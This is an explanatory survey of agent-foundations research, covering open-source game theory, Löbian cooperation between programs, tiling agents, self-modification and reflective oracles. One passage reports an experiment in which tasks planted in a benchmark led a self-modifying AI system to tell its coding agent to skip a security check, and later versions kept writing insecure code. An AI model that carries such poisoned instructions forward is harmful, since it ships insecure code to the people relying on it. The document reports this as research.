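Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give a version of this kind in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Most of the team is at ETH Zürich, and none of them wrote the original paper. Critch had assumed that the work a formal system needs to check a proof of length ℓ is proportional to ℓ. For their own system, Duclaux and colleagues proved only that the work is at most a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. This is enough for the theorem, which only requires checking proofs whose length grows like a power of log k. However, the bound is little help in working out practical limits. For example, the sixteenth power of log₂ k stays below k only once k exceeds about 3.5 × 10³².

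Lionel Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey inviting mathematicians with no background in the field, includes an open problem about the size of the threshold. The survey is arranged by branch of mathematics, and its first theorem is that FairBot cooperates with itself. Levine calls this result deeply surprising and proves it from Löb's theorem in a few lines. He then asks how many symbols the shortest proof of P, the theorem's conclusion, might need if the shortest proof of its premise, "if P is provable, then P", has k symbols. Given a polynomial bound with explicit constants, a programmer could calculate how large a search limit FairBot needs. As an experiment for beginners, Levine suggests picking two simple programs and a weak formal system and tabulating the smallest limit at which the programs cooperate.

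One step of Levine's problem relies on "the repaired cooperation argument", a phrase probably explained by his note on how he wrote the survey. Levine had asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, to check a collection of open problems that another model had drafted. While checking the one about Löb's theorem, it found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026, seven years after the proof was published. His original caution about results that nobody had written up was therefore reasonable, and it applied to his own write-up too.

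### The 2022 list of open problems

Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell published *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* in 2022. This was the work of a mixed team, since Critch had been at MIRI. They studied a small collection of programs with limited proof search and asked how particular pairs would play. Four of the programs are:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| DUPOC | Defects unless it proves that the opponent cooperates |
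| CUPOD | Cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects |
| CIMCIC | Cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's |
| DIMCID | Defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection |

DUPOC, which is another name for FairBot-k, defects by default but cooperates with a copy of itself. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD cooperates by default and so looks friendlier. If there is a short proof that both copies defect, both find it and defect, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

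Open Problem 3 on the list is to determine what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for a formal system called S, without using Löb's theorem. S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof in S gives another valid proof of the same length.

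The same exchange of "cooperate" and "defect" turns DUPOC's code into CUPOD's. "Look for a proof that the opponent cooperates, and defect if there is none" becomes "look for a proof that the opponent defects, and cooperate if there is none". When the two programs play each other, their searches therefore either both succeed or both fail. If both succeed, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. If both fail, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so only the second outcome is possible, whatever the search limit. With the usual payoffs, DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0.

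Much of the work deals with a technical obstacle. Statements in S refer to programs by number, and exchanging the two action symbols doesn't change a number, so the exchanged statement would still be about DUPOC when it should be about CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues solved this by building each program's name out of the two action symbols, so that the exchange turns one program's name into the other's.

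The solution depends on these choices. Critch, Dennis and Russell didn't specify a formal system, only properties that it should have. In a system that writes 0 for "cooperate" and 1 for "defect", swapping the two may make a proof invalid or change its length, so the argument doesn't settle the problem for every system the 2022 paper allowed.

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, which gave an example in which DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects against any given program once its search limit is large enough. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". A proof that DIMCID defects would make the "if" clause false and the whole conditional provable, so DIMCID would defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that DIMCID does defect. This argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does. The program that took five dollars instead of ten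 went wrong in much the same way.

This settles Open Problem 6, the question of how DUPOC plays against DIMCID. DIMCID defects, so DUPOC cannot find a proof that DIMCID cooperates and therefore defects too.

This was fully an outside extension, because Duclaux and colleagues took the programs from the 2014 and 2022 papers, kept their rules fixed, and proved more about them. They also had to choose a formal system themselves, because the earlier papers had left part of the standard for a solution open.

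### When a search fails

Some of the 2022 problems remain unsolved because it can be hard to prove that a search has failed. For example, a program might search the proof system S for a proof of length at most k that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect if it doesn't. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. But S can't prove within length k that the search fails and the program therefore defects, because the program would have found that proof. Proving that a search of length k has failed may therefore take a proof longer than k.

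This matters whenever one program has to prove that another will fall back on its default move. PrudentBot has to do so when it checks that a FairBot would defect against DefectBot. In the original paper, PrudentBot could rely on the stronger system PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues point out that when proof searches have limits, there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger limit.

They built a version of PrudentBot that uses the same limit k for both of its tests. This answers Open Problem 9, which asked for a PrudentBot with limited resources, but nobody knows whether this program cooperates with a copy of itself or with FairBot-k. It cooperates if the necessary proofs fit within k, and otherwise both sides defect. If the proofs fit, S can prove in about k symbols that it has no contradiction of length up to about k.

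Whether any system like S can do this is an open question in logic. For each n, S can prove, by checking every case, that no proof of length n or less ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest such proof has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0, but a proof of about n symbols may or may not exist. Open Problem 5, CUPOD against CIMCIC, depends on the same question. In 2022, three outcomes were still possible, and Duclaux and colleagues could show only which proofs would have to be short for each to occur.

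The remark that the 2014 theorems hold with the right parameters may still be correct. A much larger limit for PrudentBot's second test might serve the same purpose as PA+1. But choosing the parameters is harder than the remark implies, and for PrudentBot it leads to an unsolved problem.

### Two formalizations in Lean

Self-referential proofs with length limits are easy to get wrong, as the gap in Critch's proof and the mistake about DIMCID show. Two projects have therefore rewritten parts of the theory in Lean 4, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step.

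A. M. Berns formalized the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues in a 2026 library called *Formalized Agent Foundations*. This formalization has no limits on proof length, so it covers the calculations with worlds but not the programs that stop searching for a proof once they reach a limit. Duclaux and colleagues formalized the theory with limits and believe they were the first to do so.

Their formalization has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorems, but language models from Anthropic wrote most of the code. This doesn't weaken the proofs, because Lean's kernel rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. Readers still have to trust that the definitions mean what they should, for example that "length of a proof" measures what they'd expect. Duclaux and colleagues reduced the definitions readers must trust to ten of their own, on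 top of an existing library for mathematical logic, and added no axioms beyond Lean's usual three.

### Programs that see less than the full code

It is a strong assumption that players know each other's exact source code. Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues studied a much weaker one in *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023). In their games, each program receives only one number, which measures how much the two programs differ, and uses it to choose a move or a probability for each move. Such a program is closer to CliqueBot than to FairBot, because it responds to similarity and doesn't try to prove anything about its opponent's behavior.

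Duclaux and colleagues proved a general theorem about when such partial information is useless. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player likes. Then the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomization are the equilibria of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. If both were cooperating, either player could switch to a program that defects but looks the same. The opponent would still cooperate, so the player who switched would get 3 instead of 2.

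No such replacement is possible when the players see each other's full source code, because any change is visible. A similarity score rules out the replacement only if programs that behave differently also get different scores. The theorem specifies what the players must know about each other, but it builds on Tennenholtz's idea of program equilibrium and does not use Löb's theorem.

### Simulation instead of proof

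Some researchers think proof is the wrong tool for getting programs to cooperate. Oesterheld showed in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) how programs can cooperate by simulating each other without getting stuck in an infinite loop. The program usually runs the opponent's code and bases its own move on the result, but with some small probability it acts without running it. In a paper for the 2025 AAAI conference, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer worked out which equilibria such programs can reach.

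Suppose the program cooperates outright one time in twenty and otherwise copies what the opponent does in the simulation. When it meets its copy, each simulates the other simulating it, but at every level the chain has a one-in-twenty chance of stopping. It stops after twenty levels on average, always with cooperation, and every level above copies that move, so the two programs cooperate. When the program meets DefectBot, the simulation shows a defection, and the program also defects nineteen times out of twenty.

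Levine reports that supporters of this approach consider it more robust than the Löbian one, and less mind-bending. It needs less machinery, since nobody has to choose a formal system or a way of measuring proofs, and it avoids the difficulties with failed searches. Proof search is also far too slow to use, so Duclaux and colleagues determine how their programs would play by proving theorems about them instead of running the searches.

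On the other side, they regard simulation and proof as two forms of the same thing, since a simulation that finishes is a proof of what the simulated program does. Simulation also scores slightly lower against DefectBot. The program in the example gets 0 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 0.95, while FairBot always gets 1. And a proof can establish things that a single run can't, such as the conditional "if I cooperate, so will my opponent" that CIMCIC looks for. For anyone who wants to build such programs today, these advantages probably don't justify the computation needed to search for proofs.

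The simulation papers have the same goal as FairBot, cooperation between programs even when their code differs, and they belong to the literature that Tennenholtz started. But they reach it without provability logic or Löb's theorem, so they are better evidence that outsiders care about the problem than that outsiders adopted MIRI's way of solving it.

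## What did the tiling-agent papers prove, and what became of their problem?

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but it makes it harder for an agent to build another agent like itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in their 2013 draft on tiling agents. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the draft, they refined the work at two MIRI workshops, one in November 2012 with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano and another in April 2013.

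A hypothetical agent has the goal G of keeping a greenhouse above freezing all winter. It reasons in a formal system S that includes Peano Arithmetic, and it takes an action b only if it finds a proof in S that b leads to G (b → G). One possible action is to build a successor, a faster machine with the same goal and rule. The agent may do this only if it can prove that building the successor leads to G.

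The agent can't find this proof by predicting what a smarter successor will do, so it needs general reasons to trust the successor, just as we can expect a strong chess program to win without knowing its moves. Fallenstein and Soares called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

### The Löbian obstacle

The natural argument for building the successor has five steps:

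1. The successor's code shows that it takes an action b only if S proves b → G.
2. The successor will take some action, though its parent doesn't know which.
3. So S proves b → G for whichever action b the successor takes.
4. Whatever S proves is true, so b → G is true.
5. The successor takes action b, so G comes about.

The problem arises at step 4. Because the parent reasons in S, S would have to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only for actions where it already proves b → G. If S proved it for every action, S would also prove that opening all the windows in January keeps the greenhouse warm. If S asserted its own soundness for every sentence, including 0 = 1, it would prove 0 = 1 and therefore every other sentence.

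The parent could avoid step 4 by proving b → G separately for each action the successor might take. But it would then have done the successor's thinking in advance, and would have little reason to build the successor.

### Trust that runs out

A consistent system can't prove that all its own theorems are true, but it can prove that all the theorems of a weaker system are true. Let PA(0) be Peano Arithmetic, and let each PA(n+1) be PA(n) plus the assumption that everything PA(n) proves is true.

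Suppose an agent reasons in PA(3), which has three layers of these assumptions, and considers a successor that acts on proofs in PA(2). Step 4 now requires only that whatever PA(2) proves is true. PA(3) contains this assumption, so the agent can build the successor. The successor can then build an agent that uses PA(1), and the chain continues until no layers are left.

| Agent reasons in | Strongest successor it can approve | Handovers left |
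|---|---|---|
| PA(3) | one that reasons in PA(2) | 3 |
| PA(2) | one that reasons in PA(1) | 2 |
| PA(1) | one that reasons in PA(0) | 1 |
| PA(0) | none that uses Peano Arithmetic | 0 |

The last agent can still act on its own proofs, but it can't approve a successor that acts on proofs in the same system. Adding layers only postpones this, since an agent with a million layers gets a million handovers. An agent could also start from a system that trusts PA(n) for every whole number n, but it would have to pick a particular n for its successor, which would again limit the number of handovers. Each successor also reasons in a weaker system than its parent, which is odd for an agent that is supposed to improve itself.

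Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which the chain never ends and no agent's deductive power falls below a fixed level. One uses an infinite list of systems. In outline, system n assumes that system n + 1 is sound unless the number n encodes a proof that standard set theory contradicts itself. An agent can check this for any particular n, so if set theory is consistent, each system can prove that the next is sound. Löb's theorem doesn't defeat the construction because none of the systems can prove that this continues forever. The drawback is that the agent's trust in its successor depends on a fact about set theory that has nothing to do with the greenhouse.

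The other construction, parametric polymorphism, leaves the number of layers unspecified. An agent reasons as if it had κ layers and its successor had κ − 1, but κ never gets a value, so both can use the same system. In effect, the agent proves that G will come about if enough layers remain.

### Good enough, but not best

All these agents check only whether an action leads to G. If G is "utility of at least 10", an agent with a proof that some plan yields 10 may follow that plan even when another would yield 1,000. Bill Hibbard pointed out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that such agents are not utility-maximizers.

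The threshold lets a parent approve a successor without knowing its plans, since every action the rule permits is good enough. A maximizer has to compare building this successor with its other options, so it needs to know how much utility the successor will obtain, which depends on actions it can't predict. Fallenstein and Soares argued in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) that standard expected utility theory doesn't address this difficulty, because it assumes the agent can work out the value of every action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had included a very crude extension to probabilities and expected utility in their paper, but they left open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow when it reasons with probabilities.

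Trusting a successor too much is also dangerous, as Yudkowsky's 2013 procrastination paradox shows. An agent has to press a button at some point, and each day it can press it or leave the job to the next day's version of itself. If it trusts that version completely, it can justify waiting, because tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that someone will press the button. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button. A good solution to the Löbian obstacle has to allow trust in a successor without permitting this endless delay.

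### A reply from mathematical logic

Six months after the draft came out, Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, took up its problem in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013). He thanked the participants of a MIRI workshop that December for discussing the topic with him.

Weaver began with a machine that may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. He adapted most of his cases from the draft. In one, the machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same system S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can then conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true, so it has to check the assistant's proof line by line. In another, the machine has a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A is too long for any machine to write out.

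Letting the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A could fix both cases. But the machine might prove only "A is true or A is provable". A is true either way, yet the machine has proved neither of the sentences that would permit the action.

Another question in the draft was whether S could prove "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, A(n) is provable". Weaver showed that no consistent system of the usual kind has this property. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof in S of 0 = 1". S proves "for every n, A(n) is provable" by considering two cases. If n encodes no such proof, a calculation in S shows this. If n does encode one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If S had the property, it would therefore also prove that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. This would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Weaver credited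 the main step to a 1962 paper by the logician Solomon Feferman.

His own solution replaces truth with "assertibility", meaning that someone has a perfect rational justification for asserting a sentence. If A holds, then A is assertible, but the rules omit the converse and the law that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. These omissions keep the system consistent even with a sentence L that means "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. With the converse rule, one could then prove that L is not assertible, which is L itself, so L would be both true and false.

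Weaver's system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, whereas by Löb's theorem an ordinary system cannot prove that all its theorems are true. Weaver also proved that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic is assertible in the system. A machine that may act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A can handle every case above.

Approving a successor is harder, because the parent has to accept all the successor's future judgments at once. One option is to let the successor prove theorems but never act. For successors that do act, Weaver used an endless sequence of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. The parent may act only if it can prove that its action makes G assertible κ₁ times over, that is, assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The successor has to prove only that its action makes G assertible κ₂ times over. The parent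 knows that the successor will have this proof and that whatever is provable is assertible, which adds one level. Since κ₂ + 1 is κ₁, the parent may build the successor.

Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so the κs have to include non-standard numbers. Weaver said the draft's constructions were clever but had the same "nonstandard flavor", and that this was probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem. His own solution also has an important drawback, because an agent can act without proving that G will come about. It appears to permit a chain in which each agent only builds the next one, as in the procrastination paradox.

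Weaver's paper is an outside extension because he used the same agents as the draft, answered one of its questions and proved new theorems about successors. However, he had already worked out the axioms for assertibility in a 2011 manuscript, so he was applying his own method to MIRI's problem rather than imitating MIRI's solution.

### Reflection in a theorem prover

Fallenstein, who worked at MIRI, and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, put part of the theory into software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They gave HOL4, a proof checker that works much like Lean, a principle for inferring φ from "φ is provable".

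Löb's theorem means that HOL can't justify this principle by itself. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed that there is a large cardinal, an infinite set big enough to let one build a model of HOL inside HOL. Whatever HOL proves is true in the model, and they showed how to ensure that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. For a program that replaces itself again and again, they needed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. This hierarchy is the counterpart of the layers PA(3), PA(2) and PA(1), in a form that a programmer could use.

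### The same theorem in the logic of knowledge

Logicians who study knowledge and belief write "the agent knows φ" with an operator that behaves much like □. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argued that the most popular of these systems fail for agents that can think about sentences like "if I know this sentence, then pigs can fly".

In S5, the standard logic of knowledge, agents know all theorems and all consequences of what they know. If they know something, they also know that they know it. Together with self-referential sentences, these rules are enough to derive Löb's theorem. But S5 also assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, and combined with Löb's theorem, this implies that the agent knows every sentence, including false ones. KD45, the standard logic of belief, also fails, even though it assumes only that an agent's beliefs don't contradict each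 other. Ahrenbach proposed two weaker logics that avoid the problem. He didn't want to give up the principle that people can know only what is true, because he thought that would go against the whole history of Western philosophy.

Defenders of S5 can reply that its language contains no such sentences. Ahrenbach answers that logicians often add common knowledge to S5, and that common knowledge is self-referential, since φ is common knowledge if φ is true and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge. This answer isn't convincing, because the sentence about pigs puts the agent's knowledge in an "if" clause, which the definition of common knowledge doesn't do, and S5 stays consistent when common knowledge is added. He is more convincing when he says that people plainly can think about such sentences, so a logic of human knowledge should be able to handle them.

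Ahrenbach took the name "Löbian obstacle" from MIRI's work, but his proofs follow Löb and the logician Raymond Smullyan, who had already applied Löb's theorem to belief. The proofs involve no goals, actions or successors. His work is therefore at most a borderline case of an outside researcher extending MIRI's results.

### Self-modification without the Löbian obstacle

Hibbard argued for studying self-modifying agents without proofs, partly because AI had begun to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. An agent that proves something about the world also has to assume probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its own memory. Hibbard considered these assumptions arbitrary, so he thought such proofs were no more reliable than statistical calculations. Fallenstein and Soares didn't expect real agents to rely entirely on proofs either, but they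 considered proof the best available formal model of trust in a successor.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues asked instead whether an agent that can rewrite its own goals would choose to do so. An agent that judges the future by whatever goals it will have then would give itself goals that are trivially easy to satisfy. An agent that foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges them by its present goals has no such incentive, so its ability to self-modify is harmless. These agents are perfectly rational and can evaluate any outcome, so the Löbian obstacle never comes up.

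*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), which came out of a 2019 research program on AI safety, examines imperfect agents. If an agent sometimes fails to choose the best action, a bad modification can make later modifications worse, and the agent's performance can deteriorate exponentially. Slightly wrong values, an inaccurate model of the environment, and a wrong rate for discounting the future didn't cause harm that grew over time. The paper is incremental because it drops one assumption of the 2016 work and keeps the rest of the question. Work on tiling agents has no equally clear example of an incremental paper.

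*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) appeared ten years after the work by Everitt and colleagues. It covers AI systems that propose changes to their own code. An automated gate, such as a set of tests or another model that reviews code, accepts or rejects each change. Moser and colleagues, most of whom work at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, asked whether a gate could accept every real improvement and reject every other change.

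They proved that no gate that always reaches a decision can do this for every possible program. Let a program's score be 1 if it eventually outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and suppose the current program scores 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, one can write a program that uses its own code as data. So let the proposed program run the gate on itself and then do the following:

- If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0, so the gate has accepted something that isn't an improvement.
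- If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result. They add that searching a list of proposals for a single improvement is no easier, even for a program that can read the code that generates the list.

The guarantee holds again if the gate limits how long it runs each program and how many proposals it considers. It can then run every proposal and measure what each one does within the time limit. The troublesome program no longer works, because it would have to run the gate, which takes longer than the limit allows.

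A gate with a time limit can still let a system get steadily worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but exceeds the time limit on all of them, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update makes the program fast enough on one task but breaks another, which raises the measured score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5, and every update has passed the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest an occasional check with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

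Moser and colleagues mention the 2013 draft in their discussion of related work, as an example of the difficulties that arise when agents reason about their successors. Their theorem uses none of its definitions, and the two results are about different things. They note that a gate can avoid false approvals by accepting only changes that come with a proof, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself. Such a gate will miss infinitely many improvements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents follow the same kind of rule, and because of the Löbian obstacle, the simplest of them miss one group of improvements, successors that act on proofs in the same system.

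In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) also describe the Gödel machine as a theoretical model of self-rewriting when they define recursive self-improvement. They start from a textbook definition of machine learning and separate three things that can change in a system. In a coding agent, these might be an instruction to run tests, a rule for choosing training examples, and the procedure for revising such rules. They count a system as recursively self-improving only if it changes the revision procedure and then uses the new version. Their definition does not use tiling agents.

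Pu and colleagues ask what later versions of a self-modifying system inherit, and they can draw on experiments. In one, researchers planted tasks in a benchmark, which led the system to tell its coding agent to skip a security check on websites. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after the system had evolved further on a clean benchmark. An engineer can study this kind of failure without knowing provability logic.

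### What the draft offered a newcomer

A newcomer in 2013 would have found a clear puzzle in the draft, with an obstacle that takes only five steps to explain. The draft offered less to build on beyond the puzzle. Its solutions required a good knowledge of mathematical logic, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published no journal version.

It was also hard to tell what would count as progress. Weaver could settle the question about "every n" because it had a yes-or-no answer, and he did so in a paragraph. The larger question of how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions had no similar test. A proposal could meet every formal condition its author set and still seem to leave the intended problem unsolved, as Weaver's does if it lets agents delegate forever.

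Informal follow-ups did appear. The *Tiling Agents* index on the online forum LessWrong lists an extension of parametric polymorphism from 2014 and a "very early draft" on logics that tolerate contradictions from 2015. One contributor posted a "preliminary attempt" at a probabilistic version in 2018. In a separate post, the same contributor explained why tiling is hard for logical inductors, which can trust their own later beliefs to some extent. None of these four posts drew more than 11 comments, while the announcement of the 2013 draft drew 259. The idea of tiling has lasted better as a test for other proposals. For example, one objection to quantilizers is that they don't tile.

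Abram Demski, who left MIRI in 2024, has since returned to the problem with another mixed team. They explain why small results are hard to get. A proof that an agent with some good property will build only successors that share it also depends on other facts about how the agent reasons and chooses. The successors must share those features too, or the proof fails when they build successors of their own. A researcher therefore usually has to analyze a whole agent design, rather than prove something about one property and leave the rest to others.

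Some sympathetic readers would rather change the problem. One, commenting on Demski's post *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), suggested assuming that part of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the system it trains becomes very powerful. The reader expected this assumption to make useful properties easier to prove, because it would avoid much of the difficulty that the Löbian obstacle adds. But it would also exclude the case that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff started from, in which an agent can replace every part of itself.

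## What problem in game theory do reflective oracles solve, and who uses them now?

Suppose two programs play Matching Pennies, in which Row wins if the pennies match and Column wins if they differ. Each program has unlimited computing time and a copy of the other's code. If each runs the other's code to predict its move, neither ever finishes, just as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without randomness, a better method of prediction wouldn't help, because one program must lose, and it would have made the other move if it had predicted its opponent correctly.

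Fallenstein and colleagues point out that more computing power doesn't solve this. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A player with one could predict any ordinary program, but couldn't in general predict an opponent that also has one.

Classical game theory lets the players randomize and assumes they play a Nash equilibrium, which here means heads with probability one half. This avoids the regress, but it doesn't explain why players who don't know each other's strategies would end up at an equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player whose opponent has usually chosen rock has good reason to choose paper, although the equilibrium is to choose each move equally often.

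### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed how players who repeat the same game forever could learn to play an equilibrium. Each player begins with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be following. After every round, the player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and always plays the best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability, however small, on the strategies the others actually follow.

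The condition is hard to meet because the other players also choose best responses to their own priors. If the priors cover a set of strategies, that set must also contain the best responses to those priors. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set with this property.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set of strategies that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever, except that one has no such round and so never defects first. A player who believes the opponent is using one of these strategies does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the set. But if Tit for Tat is added, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last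 move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

Adding the missing best response doesn't fix this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that when one player's set grows, the other player's beliefs change, and so does its best response. The new best response may be missing from the first player's set, and adding it starts the same process again.

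A prior cannot give every possible strategy a positive probability, because there are too many. The set of all computable strategies is small enough, but the best response to a prior over that set is usually not computable, so that response falls outside the set.

Later results suggested that the problem might have no good solution. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in games like Matching Pennies, no set of strategies can have all of these properties:

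- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomizes, the set has a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives at least some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. They added a tiny random amount to each payoff in Matching Pennies. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value, and after the change this almost never happens. The players therefore stop randomizing, so at least one of them must predict incorrectly or fail to play a best response.

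### What a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may flip coins and may consult the same oracle. A question has three parts: a program T, an input x, and a threshold p between 0 and 1. Roughly, it asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle O must follow two rules:

1. If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
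2. If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, O answers 0.

When neither rule applies, O may answer at random. For a program that always finishes with an output of 0 or 1, neither rule applies only if the probability of a 1 is exactly p.

The oracle's answers are less constrained for programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.7. Between them, Leike and colleagues allow any answer. A stricter version requires the oracle to pick one number in that range, say 0.6, and to answer every question as if the program output 1 with that probability. This turns every program, even one that may never stop, into a complete set of probabilities.

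The hard case is a program that queries the oracle about its own output and does the opposite. Let L be the program that queries whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns 1 and outputs 1 if the oracle returns 0. If the oracle returns 1 with probability r, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

If 1 − r is greater than 1/2, rule 1 requires the oracle always to answer 1. Then r is 1 and 1 − r is 0, a contradiction. If 1 − r is less than 1/2, L outputs 0 with probability greater than 1/2, so rule 2 requires the oracle always to answer 0. Then r is 0 and 1 − r is 1, also a contradiction. So r must be 1/2 for every reflective oracle. The oracle flips a fair coin, L outputs 1 half the time, and neither rule applies.

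### From oracles to Nash equilibria and back

Fallenstein and colleagues built agents that choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with a single oracle query. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent has a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, which is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half, and takes the action the oracle returns. It never has to run its opponent's code, so there is no regress.

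In Matching Pennies, suppose Row plays heads (action 1) with probability r and Column does so with probability q. Row wins if the pennies match and Column wins if they differ, with a win worth 1 and a loss 0. For Row, u(1) is q and u(0) is 1 − q, so Row's program E outputs 1 with probability q. Column's E outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If q were above one half, the oracle would make Row play heads every time. Column's E would then never output 1, so the oracle would make Column play tails every time and q would be 0, which is a contradiction. A value of q below one half leads to a similar contradiction. Both players must therefore play heads half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium.

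This holds for any number of players. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle obeys its two rules for the questions they ask. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it, so in a game with several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play. Unlike FairBots in a program equilibrium, two of these agents will defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, since mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium.

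To show that reflective oracles exist, Fallenstein and colleagues turned a finite list of questions into a game. The questions are about programs that consult the oracle only on that list, and only a limited number of times. Each question has a main player, who can choose 1 or 0. The payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that the program in the question outputs 1, and the payoff for choosing 0 is the threshold p. The player therefore prefers 1 exactly when rule 1 requires that answer, and 0 exactly when rule 2 does.

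A program may consult the oracle several times and needs a fresh random answer each time, so the game also has players who copy each main player. Other players play a version of Matching Pennies against the copies, which forces each copy to use the same probabilities as its main player. Ten questions about programs that consult the oracle at most three times require 70 players. Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, and the main players' probabilities in that equilibrium are the oracle's answers.

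When there are infinitely many questions, the proof uses a general fixed-point theorem. Each candidate oracle determines how every program would behave when using it, and that behaviour determines which answers would be correct. The theorem guarantees that at least one candidate gives correct answers about the behaviour it produces. The proof doesn't show how to find such an oracle.

### AIXI and the 2016 result

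Reflective oracles soon proved useful for AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, giving simpler ones more weight. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No program can run AIXI, so when two AIXIs meet, neither has the other among its hypotheses, and both lack a grain of truth.

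Hutter put the grain of truth problem on a published list of open problems in 2009, six years before reflective oracles existed. In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, all at MIRI, described a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. This "reflective AIXI" can run on a machine with the oracle, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain agents like itself.

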